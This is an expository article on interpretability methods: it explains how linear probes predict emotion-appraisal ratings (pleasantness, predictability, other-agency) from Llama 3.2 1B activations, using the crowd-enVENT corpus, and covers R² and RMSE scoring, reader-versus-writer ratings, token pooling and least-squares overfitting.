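# Linear probes for appraisal dimensions in language model activations

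## Appraisals, activations and linear probes

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a known property of a text from a language model's activations. To build one, researchers run texts through the language model, record the activation for each text (the vector of numbers the model computes at a chosen point), and fit a linear formula that predicts the property from this vector. An appraisal probe predicts a person's judgement of an event on one scale, such as how pleasant it was or how much someone else caused it. Psychologists use these judgements to explain why a person feels angry after one mishap and guilty after another.

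In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) fitted appraisal probes to the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They then tried to change the emotion the model named by shifting its activations along the directions they had found.

### How appraisals tell emotions apart

Appraisal theory holds that a person's emotional reaction to an event depends on their subjective evaluation of it (Scherer, 1997). The same event can therefore frighten one person and amuse another. Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, trace the current theories to Magda Arnold's work of 1960. In the 1980s, several researchers, working mostly independently, proposed lists of the evaluations that matter. These lists share many of the same dimensions, including novelty, pleasantness, certainty,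 bearing on one's goals, agency, ability to cope and fit with social norms.

Appraisal theory competes with two older ideas. One proposes a handful of basic emotions, each with its own innate programme. The other places every emotion in a space of two or three dimensions of feeling, usually pleasantness and activation. Ellsworth and Scherer argue that levels of pleasantness and activation alone cannot distinguish fear from anger, and that one also has to know how the person interprets the situation.

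Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth tested this in 1985 by asking people to recall a time they had felt a particular emotion and rate the situation on a set of questions. The answers fell along six dimensions. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) lists them as pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, human agency (oneself or another person) and situational control (people or impersonal circumstances). Almost all of the 15 emotions in the study had their own combination, though shame closely resembled guilt and anger closely resembled contempt. In Scherer's version of the theory, evaluations happen in sequence. A person first registers that something is new, then whether it is pleasant, and only then works out causes, consequences and chances of coping. The emotion changes with each evaluation.

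Tak and colleagues steer the model along three dimensions in particular: pleasantness, predictability and other-agency. Their ratings come from crowd-enVENT, the corpus that Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, collected from people who described an event in their own lives and then rated it from 1 to 5. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, print the statements behind the ratings, and these serve as working definitions:

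- **Pleasantness:** "The event was pleasant."
- **Predictability:** "I could have predicted the occurrence of the event."
- **Other-agency:** "The event was caused by someone else's behavior." The corpus calls this item others' responsibility; other-agency appears to be Tak and colleagues' name for it.

The wording matters because Ellsworth and Smith asked how well people in a situation could predict what was going to happen, while the crowd-enVENT item concerns whether the event itself was foreseeable. A student who fails an exam after not studying all term could score high on the crowd-enVENT item but low on Ellsworth and Smith's if they don't know how their parents will react. Predictability also has a more specific place in Scherer's model than "certainty" would suggest. A diagram in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* puts it under novelty, next to suddenness and familiarity.

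Studies also measure agency differently. Smith and Ellsworth used a single axis from oneself to other people. The corpus has separate items for the responsibility of the writer, other people and circumstances, so a landslide can score 1 for both the writer and other people, and a quarrel in which both sides were at fault can score high for both.

In 1985, Smith and Ellsworth calculated the positions of emotions on these dimensions, which show how far the dimensions separate them. *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues, 2020) reprints some of these positions. The number for responsibility is positive when the person felt responsible and negative when someone else was.

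| Emotion | Unpleasantness | Responsibility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | −1.46 | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Anger | 0.85 | −0.94 | −0.29 |
| Guilt | 0.60 | 1.31 | −0.15 |
| Fear | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.73 |

Anger and guilt differ by only 0.25 on unpleasantness but by 2.25 on responsibility. Fear stands out for its uncertainty. This excerpt omits pride and surprise. In the crowd-enVENT ratings, pride and guilt both go with one's own agency, but pride goes with pleasant events and guilt with unpleasant ones (Tak and colleagues' sentence on this pair reverses the two, evidently by mistake). Hofmann and colleagues connect surprise with low certainty. Surprise can be welcome or unwelcome, so pleasantness alone does not identify it.

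The support for these patterns is uneven. In 1988 Ellsworth and Smith reversed the method. They asked 240 students to recall an unpleasant experience that they had appraised in a given way, and only then asked what they had felt. Students who recalled events that other people controlled averaged 5.80 on a nine-point scale of anger, against 4.51 for those who recalled events they controlled themselves. The corresponding averages for guilt were 2.97 and 5.00. Both differences fit the theory's predictions about agency, but the predicted difference in fear between certain and uncertain situations did not appear. Of the three dimensions, predictability therefore has the weakest evidence for a consistent link to particular emotions.

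Appraisals do not determine which emotion a person feels. According to Ellsworth and Scherer, emotions can be classified correctly from the usual appraisal dimensions about 40–50% of the time. They also acknowledge a concern about circularity, because the same person often reports both the emotion and the appraisals and may adjust one to fit the other. Appraisal theorists disagree on whether appraisals cause emotions or are parts of them.

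Tak and colleagues print examples from the corpus. "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labelled pride, with pleasantness 5 and other-agency 1. "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labelled fear, with pleasantness 1 and other-agency 5. Neither sentence contains an emotion word, but most readers could guess both the emotion and the ratings. The second example is a little awkward for the three-dimension scheme, because an unpleasant event that someone else caused is the textbook profile of anger. Predictability might distinguish fear from anger here, but Tak and colleagues do not print that rating. Ellsworth and Scherer's table of profiles instead distinguishes them by the person's power to deal with the event, which is high in anger and very low in fear.

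### What a transformer layer adds

Llama 3.2 1B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of 2,048 numbers for each. Sixteen layers revise these vectors one after another, and from the final vector at the last token the model computes its prediction of the next word. The vector as it stands after layer l is the hidden state, h(l). For any one token, each layer updates it by addition:

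h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the attention output, which combines information from the hidden states of the current token and all earlier ones. The feed-forward network then transforms h(l−1) + a(l) at each token separately to produce m(l). (Tak and colleagues give this input as h(l) + a(l), presumably a misprint, since h(l) already contains m(l).) Only attention moves information between tokens, so the word "knife" must act through attention in some layer to affect the vector at the end of the prompt, where the model must name an emotion.

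The attention output a(l), the feed-forward output m(l) and the hidden state h(l) in the equation can each be used as the activation. The first two contain only what one part of one layer adds, while the hidden state contains the sum of everything so far. A model with 16 layers therefore has 48 possible activations for each token of a text.

If the vectors had two entries instead of 2,048, with the invented values h(l−1) = (2, 1), a(l) = (1, −1) and m(l) = (0, 2), the new hidden state would be their sum, (3, 2). The three original vectors can't be recovered from that sum alone.

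### From activation to rating

A regression probe predicts a rating from an activation x with one weight for each entry and one constant:

r̂ = v·x + b

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With v = (1, 0.5) and b = 0, the hidden state (3, 2) gives a predicted rating of 3 + 1 = 4. Because the formula is linear, this prediction is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three terms in the layer equation: 2.5 from the earlier hidden state, 0.5 from attention and 1 from the feed-forward network.

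The weight vector v, here called the appraisal vector, is also a direction in activation space. Moving x along v raises the predicted rating in proportion to the distance moved, while moving it perpendicular to v does not change the prediction. Tak and colleagues fit a separate v and b for each appraisal, so the probe for pleasantness does not depend on the one for other-agency.

They also fit probes that classify emotion labels. Each computes one score per label, ŷ = Wᵀx + b, where W has a column of weights for every emotion, and predicts the label with the highest score. For the cobbler, the correct label is "pride", and "joy" is as wrong as "disgust". A regression probe predicts an amount, so if the pleasantness is 5, a prediction of 4 is much better than a prediction of 1. The weights also differ in meaning. Adding the same vector to every column of W shifts all the scores equally and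 leaves the predicted label unchanged, so a single emotion's column has meaning only relative to the others, whereas an appraisal vector refers to its own scale.

The usual reason to expect such a simple formula to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts linearly in their activations, so that a concept corresponds to a direction. Tak and colleagues build on this hypothesis but list it among the limitations of their study, noting that efforts to define linearity precisely still need work. It could also hold for some concepts and fail for others. Suppose that one entry of an activation was 2 or −2, equally often, for events of pleasantness 5, and 0 for events of pleasantness 1. Squaring the entry and adding 1 would recover every rating, but the best linear formula on that entry would do no better than guessing the average. A linear probe's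 poor performance therefore doesn't show whether the information is absent or encoded nonlinearly.

### Scoring the probe

Tak and colleagues score their appraisal probes by R², which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who ignores the text and always guesses the mean rating:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose four events have ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. The predictions are off by 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and the squares of these errors add up to 0.5. The mean rating is 3, and the squared deviations from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. So R² = 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95.

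A probe that predicted 3 for every event would score 0. One that reversed the order, predicting 5, 4, 2 and 1, would score −3, and scores can go lower still. R² is also stricter than a correlation. Predictions of 2, 3, 5 and 6 are each one point too high, so their correlation with the ratings is 1 but their R² is only 0.6.

R² depends on the spread of the ratings as well as the size of the errors. If the four ratings had been 3, 3, 4 and 4, their squared deviations would add up to 1, and the same two half-point errors would lower R² to 0.5. A dimension on which people use the whole scale can therefore have a higher R² than one on which the ratings cluster, even if the typical error is equally large on both.

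The score also has to be computed on texts that weren't used to fit the probe. A probe on Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 weights and a constant, so if it were fitted to only four events, it could almost always match their ratings exactly, whatever they were. Tak and colleagues therefore report R² on a held-out test set.

A probe could earn a high held-out R² for pleasantness for several reasons. It may have found an evaluation of the event that the model computes as a step toward naming an emotion. It may also be detecting the word "delicious" in the cobbler sentence, or an emotion already encoded in the activation, since "pride" implies that the event was pleasant. The score alone doesn't show which of these the probe is using.

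## Choosing the ratings to predict

A probe cannot predict the part of a rating that depends on things the text leaves out, such as a private circumstance or a slip of memory, however good the language model is. Suppose a set of predictability ratings has a variance of 2, and 0.8 of this comes from facts no reader of the text could know. The best possible probe would then have an R² of 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6 over many new texts. An R² of 0.5 would be close to that limit, but it would be mediocre for ratings that the text fully determined.

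### The crowd-enVENT corpus

Troiano and colleagues built crowd-enVENT, the source of Tak and colleagues' ratings, between March and December 2021 through the recruitment platform Prolific. They gave each writer an emotion and asked for a real event from the writer's own life, in the form "I felt anger when..." or "because...". The writer then rated the event on 21 appraisals, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). In all, 2,379 native English speakers wrote 6,600 descriptions: 275 each for guilt and shame, and 550 each for ten other emotions and for "no particular emotion". (Tak and colleagues give slightly different totals for the same corpus.)

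The descriptions average about 20 words. In the early rounds, many people wrote about the same events, such as births and passed exams, so Troiano and colleagues began giving writers a list of topics to avoid. They also collected nearly equal numbers of texts for each emotion. This made very pleasant and very unpleasant events both common, which widens the spread of the pleasantness ratings. The same probe could therefore have a different R² on ordinary messages.

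Troiano and colleagues also collected reader ratings for 1,200 of the texts. They replaced emotion words with dots and showed each text to five people who had not written any of the texts. The readers had to imagine themselves in the writer's position, choose the emotion the writer had felt, and then estimate the writer's answers on all 21 appraisals. The 5% who came closest earned a £5 bonus. These texts have six sets of ratings each, and the remaining 5,400 have only the writer's.

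### How closely readers and models recover the ratings

Studies of this corpus usually report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between two sets of ratings. It is measured in scale points and gives large differences more weight than small ones. Averaged over the 21 appraisals, a single reader's ratings had an RMSE of 1.57 against the writer's ratings and 1.48 against those of another reader of the same text.

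Readers' error varies greatly between appraisals. Ruder and colleagues calculated it separately for each and found that a single reader had an RMSE of 1.23 on pleasantness, 1.56 on predictability and 1.60 on others' responsibility, the item that corresponds to other-agency. Troiano and colleagues report a similar pattern from earlier work in which three trained annotators gave yes-or-no appraisal labels to another set of event descriptions. The annotators' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for pleasantness and only 0.31 for certainty.

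Writers' ratings are much easier for readers to predict from some texts than from others. The average RMSE between readers and writer was 0.65 on the strawberry cobbler text, but 2.08 on a text about going into hospital, although every reader correctly chose fear. Readers couldn't tell from the text whether this was an emergency, a planned operation or a visit to someone else, and the writer's rating of predictability would depend on that. Choosing readers with relevant experience would not obviously help, since those who said they had been through something similar did slightly worse than the rest (1.60 against 1.58). Age, gender and personality made only tiny differences.

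Language models predict writers' ratings about as well as people do. Ruder and colleagues asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for the same ratings of the 1,200 texts. A single answer had an RMSE of 1.11 on pleasantness, 1.44 on predictability and 1.51 on others' responsibility, and on every appraisal it was closer to the writer's rating than a single human reader's answer was. GPT-4 was also consistent across runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 for pleasantness and 0.87 for predictability on a sample of 108 texts. This consistency doesn't show that its ratings were accurate, because on pleasantness the runs differed from one another by an RMSE of only 0.38 but from the writers' ratings by about 1.1.

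Troiano and colleagues instead fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model. Fine-tuning changes the language model's weights, while probing leaves them unchanged. Trained on 4,860 texts, RoBERTa reached an average RMSE of 1.40 on the 1,200 test texts. Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Exploratory Study into Relations between Cognitive Distortions and Emotional Appraisals*, lowered this to 1.36 with a related model. Always guessing the median rating for each appraisal gave 1.55, so the gains were modest even for models trained on writers' ratings.

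Combining several readers' ratings should reduce the error, but the two published sets of results disagree. Troiano and colleagues took a majority vote of the five readers, settling ties by the readers' confidence, and report an RMSE of 1.10 on pleasantness and 1.46 on predictability. For votes on the same texts, Ruder and colleagues report 0.57 and 1.08, or 0.63 and 1.16 with ties settled by confidence. They also report that voting reduced GPT-4's error on pleasantness from 1.15 to 0.59, which is hard to believe. A drop that large is possible only if the vote differed from a typical single answer by at least 0.56, but separate runs differed from one another by only 0.38. Ruder and colleagues may have scored the votes against something other than the writers' ratings, though they don't describe doing so. Their single-reader and single-answer results agree with the rest of the evidence, but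 their majority-vote results are best left out.

### From error to attainable R²

The RMSE can be converted to the measure that Tak and colleagues report for their probes:

R² = 1 − RMSE² / s²

Here s is the standard deviation of the writers' ratings. It can be calculated exactly from the ratings, which the University of Stuttgart's *Appraisal-based Emotion Analysis* page links to, but the estimate here comes from published results. Guessing the mean every time gives an RMSE of s, and no other constant guess gives a smaller one. Guessing the median gave an average RMSE of 1.55, so s averages at most 1.55 across the appraisals. It is probably higher than average for pleasantness, because those ratings split between good and bad events. The table therefore assumes that s is between 1.5 and 1.7. Each cell gives the RMSE, with the R² at those two values in brackets.

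| Source of the prediction | Pleasantness | Predictability | Others' responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (Ruder and colleagues) | 1.23 (0.33 to 0.48) | 1.56 (−0.08 to 0.16) | 1.60 (−0.14 to 0.11) |
| Vote of five readers (Troiano and colleagues) | 1.10 (0.46 to 0.58) | 1.46 (0.05 to 0.26) | 1.54 (−0.05 to 0.18) |
| One GPT-4 answer (Ruder and colleagues) | 1.11 (0.45 to 0.57) | 1.44 (0.08 to 0.28) | 1.51 (−0.01 to 0.21) |
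| Fine-tuned RoBERTa (Troiano and colleagues) | 1.30 (0.25 to 0.42) | 1.47 (0.04 to 0.25) | 1.57 (−0.10 to 0.15) |

The contrast between pleasantness and the other two depends only partly on the assumed range. Troiano and colleagues report the mean pleasantness for every emotion, from 1.2 for anger, disgust and sadness to 4.7 for joy. These means alone have a standard deviation of 1.33, so s for pleasantness must be at least that large (ignoring small differences between the 1,200 texts and the whole corpus). A single reader's R² on pleasantness is then at least 0.15. For predictability, the largest standard deviation possible on a scale from 1 to 5 is 2, and even then a single reader's R² would be at most 0.39.

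A reader can learn something from the text and still get a negative value in the table. Suppose four writers rate their events 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a reader who tends to choose the ends of the scale guesses 1, 1, 5 and 5. The squared errors add up to 10 and the squared deviations from the mean to 2, so R² is 1 − 10/2 = −4. Yet the correlation between the guesses and the ratings is 0.71. If we move each guess to a quarter of its original distance from 3, the guesses become 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and R² rises to 0.5, the square of the correlation.

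This is a general result. If a reader's ratings have the same mean and standard deviation as the writers' and correlate with them at r, then

R² = 2r − 1

so any correlation between 0 and 0.5 gives a negative R². After the best linear rescaling, R² becomes r². A regression probe gets this rescaling automatically, since fitting chooses its weights and its constant to minimise squared error on the writers' own scale. It would be unfair to compare its R² with the raw R² of a reader who has never seen how writers use the scale. Under the assumption of equal means and spreads, rescaling lifts a single reader to between 0.44 and 0.55 on pleasantness, between 0.21 and 0.34 on predictability, and between 0.19 and 0.31 on others' responsibility.

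Even the rescaled figures underestimate what the text allows, because each reader adds errors of their own. Averaging removes some of these. If q is the correlation between two readers, the average of k readers has a rescaled R² of

r² / [(1 + (k − 1)q) / k]

If s is 1.55 for both writers and readers, the overall RMSEs of 1.57 and 1.48 correspond to r = 0.49 and q = 0.54. The formula then gives 0.24 for one reader, 0.37 for the average of five and 0.44 for the average of a very large number. These figures are rough because they treat 21 different appraisals as one.

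RoBERTa's average error was lower than that of the readers' vote (1.40 against 1.46), although Troiano and colleagues had expected human performance to be an upper bound for their models. The readers had only the text, so at least their level of accuracy is possible from it, and their rescaled R² is closer to a lower bound on the achievable score than an upper bound. A probe could do better by learning habits of the writers that readers can't know, for example that people in this corpus rarely choose 5 for some item, or by using an emotion word that the researchers had hidden from the readers. However, a probe has to learn from a limited number of texts and can use only a linear formula, so in practice it may fall well short of the readers. Reader accuracy is a useful estimate of a good score, and a probe that beats it by a wide margin needs an explanation.

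### Appraisals the text does not mention

Every crowd-enVENT text has 21 appraisal ratings, even if it contains no evidence for some of them. Zhan, Ong and Li (2023) show in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* how often such evidence can be missing. They asked two trained linguistics students to rate 24 appraisals in 241 Reddit posts about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 9, or to mark them "not mentioned". The students chose "not mentioned" about 80% of the time for fairness, consistency with social norms and consistency with personal values, and Zhan and colleagues dropped all three from their later analyses.

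Their posts average 176 tokens, several times as long as a crowd-enVENT description, so length doesn't guarantee that a text covers an appraisal. On the 40 posts that both students annotated, they agreed well about whether a post mentioned an appraisal (0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their ratings of the appraisals that both considered present had an average rank correlation of only 0.50. This suggests that people can often tell when a text lacks evidence about an appraisal, even if they disagree about the rating when the evidence is present.

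A crowd-enVENT reader has no such option and must guess. A reader can infer a good deal about pleasantness and responsibility from "A housemate came at me with a knife", but almost nothing about whether the writer could have predicted the attack. A low rating is ambiguous too, because "not at all" can mean that a statement is false or that it hardly applies.

The effect on R² can be large. Suppose that half the texts determine the predictability rating exactly, the other half contain no clue to it, and the ratings have the same mean and variance in both halves. The best possible predictor is exactly right on the first half, predicts the mean on the second, and has an R² of 0.5. A low score could then reflect what writers chose to mention rather than anything about the language model. Crowd-enVENT doesn't mark which appraisals each text gives evidence for, but researchers could separate the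 two explanations by asking annotators to do so and scoring each probe only on the texts marked for its appraisal.

Longer descriptions seem to make the ratings easier to recover. When Ruder and colleagues grouped the 1,200 texts by length, the error of both GPT-4 and human readers fell as the texts got longer and levelled off at around 400 to 500 characters. But about 800 of the texts have no more than 100 characters, so the longer groups are comparatively small. People may also write more about certain kinds of event, so it isn't certain that the extra words themselves reduced the error.

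### Experiencer ratings or reader ratings

Appraisal theory concerns a person's own evaluation of an event, so the natural source of ratings is the person who experienced it. Hofmann, Troiano and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic*, recommend collecting appraisals directly from the experiencer where possible. Hofmann and colleagues had noted in 2020 that outside annotators have no access to the experiencer's private state.

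Like a human reader, a language model has no access to the writer's experience beyond the text. One crowd-enVENT writer was proud of having put together a funeral service for an aunt, and all five readers took the emotion to be sadness. A model whose activations represented the funeral as unpleasant would have drawn the ordinary inference from the text. If the writer rated the event as fairly pleasant, a probe that read those activations perfectly would still score lower against the writer's rating. Reader ratings are the better target for testing whether the model evaluates events as people do when they read about them, while experiencer ratings are better for testing whether it can work out what this particular person thought.

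When Troiano and colleagues averaged the ratings by emotion, the writers' and readers' means always differed by less than one point. The typical gap for a single text is larger, with an RMSE of 1.57. On every appraisal, readers agreed with one another at least as well as they agreed with the writer, and the difference between these two levels of agreement was among the largest for others' responsibility. Perhaps readers share assumptions about who is to blame for a given kind of event, and the writer has reason to reject them. Writers may also rate less consistently, because they are recalling events that can be years old. These explanations are hard to separate with only one rating per writer.

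*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from both perspectives on longer texts. A thousand people described a recent emotional event in about 95 words on average, explained their thinking about it, and then rated it on 22 appraisal items. For 500 of these narratives, five other people read the text and went through the same steps without seeing the writer's answers. The two groups' ratings had broadly similar distributions, but observers tended to rate events as more urgent than the writers did. The stronger of the six language models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched or surpassed human observers on some tasks, so the GPT-4 results should not be taken as the limit for current models.

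CAREBench is attractive for probing because its longer narratives should leave fewer appraisals to guesswork. But a thousand texts is few for a probe with 2,048 weights. Sun and colleagues also had the writers answer a chatbot's questions, and GPT-4o assembled the answers into a narrative with as little rewording as possible. Some regularities in the wording may therefore come from the chatbot's questions or its editing.

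In crowd-enVENT, too, the larger number of experiencer ratings is a reason to use them, since only 1,200 texts have reader ratings. Researchers can still use the reader ratings by fitting the probe to the writers' ratings of the other 5,400 texts and scoring it on the 1,200 against both the writer's rating and the average reader rating. A closer match with the readers would suggest that the probe had found the common interpretation of an event, but would not prove it, because an average of five people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and so is easier to predict.

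GPT-4 could rate any number of texts. Ruder and colleagues spent around €200 on more than 14,000 sets of GPT-4 ratings, while the 6,000 human sets had cost £2,188. Because GPT-4 is so consistent, its ratings would probably be easier to predict than a writer's. But a high R² would show that one language model's activations predict another's answers, including any mistakes the two models share.

### Treating a five-point scale as a number

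A regression probe treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The steps may not be equal, because Troiano and colleagues define only the two ends of the scale in words. One writer's 4 may also be another's 5. This matters because R² depends on the spacing between ratings. Suppose the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stood for strengths of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 3 and 5. A probe that predicted the ratings perfectly would put every event in the right order but would still have errors when scored against the strengths. Reporting a rank correlation next to R² shows how much of a low score comes from the spacing. Another option is ordinal regression, which keeps a single direction in activation space but learns the cutoffs between ratings along it.

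A linear probe can also predict values outside the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, it may predict 5.6 for a very pleasant event whose true rating is 5, and the extra 0.6 counts as error. Researchers can replace predictions below 1 with 1 and those above 5 with 5, which never increases the error.

The method of combining readers' answers also affects the rating. If two readers answer 1 and three answer 5, the majority vote is 5 and the mean is 3.4. Troiano and colleagues chose the majority vote because they thought averaging would flatten the differences between dimensions. For a probe judged by squared error, the mean is usually better because it reflects the readers' disagreement.

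The uneven spacing disappears if researchers reduce the scale to two categories, as Troiano and colleagues did in a second set of models. They turned ratings of 1, 2 and 3 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high", which puts a 3 in the same class as a 1 but not a 4. If all five ratings were equally common, their variance would be 2 and the difference between the classes would account for 1.5 of it, so even a perfect classifier would miss a quarter of the variation. With real ratings, the loss depends on how many people chose the middle of the scale, and is probably smaller for pleasantness than for predictability.

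Two-way scores can also mislead in ways that R² does not. Troiano and colleagues use F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that belong to a class with the share of that class that the model flags. Their fine-tuned classifier averaged 0.75 and the readers' vote 0.62, a much wider lead than the RMSEs suggest. But the classifier scored highest (0.92) on violations of norms, which writers rated at about 1.8 on average, and lowest (0.48) on attention, which they rated at about 3.7. If F1 measured success at finding the "high" texts, one would expect a higher score on attention than on norm violations, as the readers had (0.74 and 0.56). The classifier's figures may instead describe the "low" class, in which case they are not directly comparable with the readers' scores.

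## Extracting activations and fitting the probe

An activation depends on the whole prompt, so researchers must first choose a task for the language model to perform on each text. Tak and colleagues had it name an emotion. Their main prompt contains the question "What are the inferred emotions in the following contexts?" and two solved examples: "My first child was born", with the answer "joy", and "My dog died last week", with the answer "sadness". These solved examples, known as few-shot examples, show the model the format of the task without changing its weights. The crowd-enVENT text follows, and the prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model's next word should be the writer's emotion.

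Even with the examples, Llama 3.2 1B rarely produced the writer's label when it could choose any word. It might answer "happiness" where the corpus has "joy". Tak and colleagues therefore compared only the model's scores for the corpus's 13 labels and took the highest-scoring label as its answer. The model then agreed with the writer on 2,740 of the 6,600 texts, or 42%. Human readers agree with the writer about half the time, and random guessing would agree about 7% of the time.

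Tak and colleagues analysed only the texts that a model had labelled correctly, to study cases where it had evidently understood the task. At least 2,700 texts remained for each model. The filter changes the mix of emotions, which can bias a probe's score. For Llama 3.2 1B, it keeps 459 of the 550 anger texts but only 6 of the 275 shame texts.

The appraisal probes probably used this filtered set. The paper introduces the filter as applying to the rest of the analysis, but doesn't mention it again when describing the appraisal probes. The charts of the later steering experiments support this reading but don't settle the question. Their axis is marked up to 2,500 texts, which fits a total of 2,740 but not 6,600.

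The emotion experiments covered ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Tak and colleagues report appraisal probes only for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity they found between the ten models therefore concerns emotion labels, and appraisals may or may not follow the same pattern in the other nine.

### Recording the activations

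The language model has to process each prompt only once, while software copies the last token's 48 activations, one from each site in each layer. For all 6,600 texts, that is about 650 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a laptop can store everything the probes need.

Tak and colleagues plot results for six appraisals: pleasantness, unpleasantness, other-agency, self-agency, predictability and suddenness. Fitting one probe per appraisal at each of the 48 combinations of layer and site gives 6 × 48 = 288 probes. All 48 probes for an appraisal predict the same ratings from different activations.

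Every prompt ends with "Answer:", so the last token is always the same. Before the first layer, its vector is identical for a text about a cobbler and a text about a knife. Any difference that the probe uses must have reached this token through attention to the event description. The probe therefore cannot distinguish texts by the identity of the token it is applied to, but attention can still bring over information about a single word such as "delicious".

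### Last token, average or every token

Tak and colleagues chose the last token because the model computes its next word from it. They tested this choice by fitting emotion probes to each of the last five tokens, which include the end of the event description. Accuracy rose steadily towards the final token, and the last token of the description did not stand out. The emotion probes also gave similar results across four wordings of the prompt and with between 1 and 12 solved examples. They don't report either test for appraisals.

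Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), probed Llama models for sentiment and found that the last token was not consistently the most informative. The prompt may explain part of the difference. The model needs emotional information at the final token when a prompt ends by asking for an emotion, but when a text ends with a full stop, it only has to predict how the text might continue.

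Pooling is an alternative that combines the activations of several tokens, most simply by averaging them. Because a linear probe's prediction is a weighted sum, applying it to the average activation of T tokens gives the same result as averaging its predictions for each token:

v·[(x₁ + … + x_T)/T] + b = [(v·x₁ + b) + … + (v·x_T + b)]/T

Suppose a pleasantness probe predicted 3 at each of the first seven words of "A housemate came at me with a knife" and 1 at "knife". The pooled prediction would be (7 × 3 + 1)/8 = 2.75, even though the last word shows that the event was unpleasant. A probe fitted to averages can partly compensate by using larger weights, but uninformative words still add noise.

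The average should include only the tokens of the event description. Because attention never draws on later tokens, the activations for the opening question and the solved examples are identical for every text. Including them would pull every average towards the same fixed vector, more strongly for short texts than for long ones.

Researchers can also keep a separate activation for every token and track how the prediction changes through the text. Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, did this in an early regression of valence (how positive or negative a text is) from GPT-2's hidden states. They ran 2 million Reddit sentences through GPT-2, and at each token, smaller models predicted the distribution of scores the finished sentence might have. For example, one output estimated the score that the finished sentence would fall below 5% of the time.

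On a million new sentences, these estimates were close to the actual proportions, with errors of less than one percentage point for valence. The predictions also changed where a reader would expect. After a positive opening, the word "but" could turn the predicted valence negative, and the range of likely endings was widest after phrases such as "I am so". However, the scores came from another language model fine-tuned to predict human judgements, not from the writers.

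When activations are extracted at every token, it is unclear which rating an appraisal probe should be trained to predict from the early tokens. A crowd-enVENT writer gave one pleasantness rating for the whole event, but "A housemate came" could be the start of a pleasant story, so those words don't contain enough information to predict the event's rating of 1. Gagne and Dayan addressed this by predicting a range of possible outcomes instead of one number.

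Using every token also adds much less data than it seems to. If 2,160 texts have 20 tokens each, they provide 43,200 activations but still only 2,160 independent ratings. All tokens from one text have to be in the same set, either training or test, or the probe could score well by recognising texts it was trained on. A high prediction at one token also doesn't show that that token caused it. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotional tone at the start of a text remains detectable in the activations for hundreds of tokens afterwards.

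### Least squares

The standard way to fit a regression probe is to choose the weights v and the constant b that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training texts. To fit v without b, we first subtract the average activation from every activation and the average rating from every rating. We then set b so that the probe predicts the average rating for the average activation.

Let X be a table with one row for each of the n training texts and one column for each of the d entries of the activation, and let r be the list of ratings, all after this subtraction. The errors are r − Xv. At the minimum, a small change in any weight leaves the sum of squared errors unchanged to first order, which gives

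Xᵀ(r − Xv) = 0

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. In words, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every entry of the activation. If some correlation were left, changing that entry's weight would reduce the error further. Solving for v gives

v = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr

This solution exists only if XᵀX has an inverse, which requires more texts than entries (n > d) and no entry that is an exact linear combination of the others. With fewer texts than entries, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the ratings perfectly, and least squares alone doesn't determine which to use.

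### How overfitting ruins the score

Least squares can fail badly even when there are slightly more texts than weights. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a true linear prediction and noise with variance σ², where "noise" covers everything the activation cannot predict linearly. Replacing r with Xv* + ε, where v* is the true weight vector and ε the noise, gives the error in the fitted weights:

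v − v* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The fitted weights therefore absorb some of the noise in the training ratings. For a new text with activation x, the expected squared error is

σ² + σ² × E[xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x]

The first term is the new text's own noise, which no probe can avoid, and the second comes from the errors in the weights. If the activations follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution and the texts are independent, the expectation in the second term equals d/(n − d − 1). Noise variance is then multiplied by

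1 + d/(n − d − 1)

and the expected test R² is

1 − (1 − R²_true) × [1 + d/(n − d − 1)]

where R²_true is the score of the true weights. (Estimating the constant b adds a very small amount that the formula ignores.)

Training on 80% of 2,700 correctly labelled texts would give n = 2,160. With d = 2,048, the denominator n − d − 1 is 111, so the noise multiplier is 1 + 2,048/111 = 19.45. If the true linear R² is 0.6, noise makes up 0.4 of the variance in the ratings, and the expected test R² is 1 − 0.4 × 19.45 = −6.8. Always guessing the mean would do far better, even though the activations contain enough linear information for an R² of 0.6.

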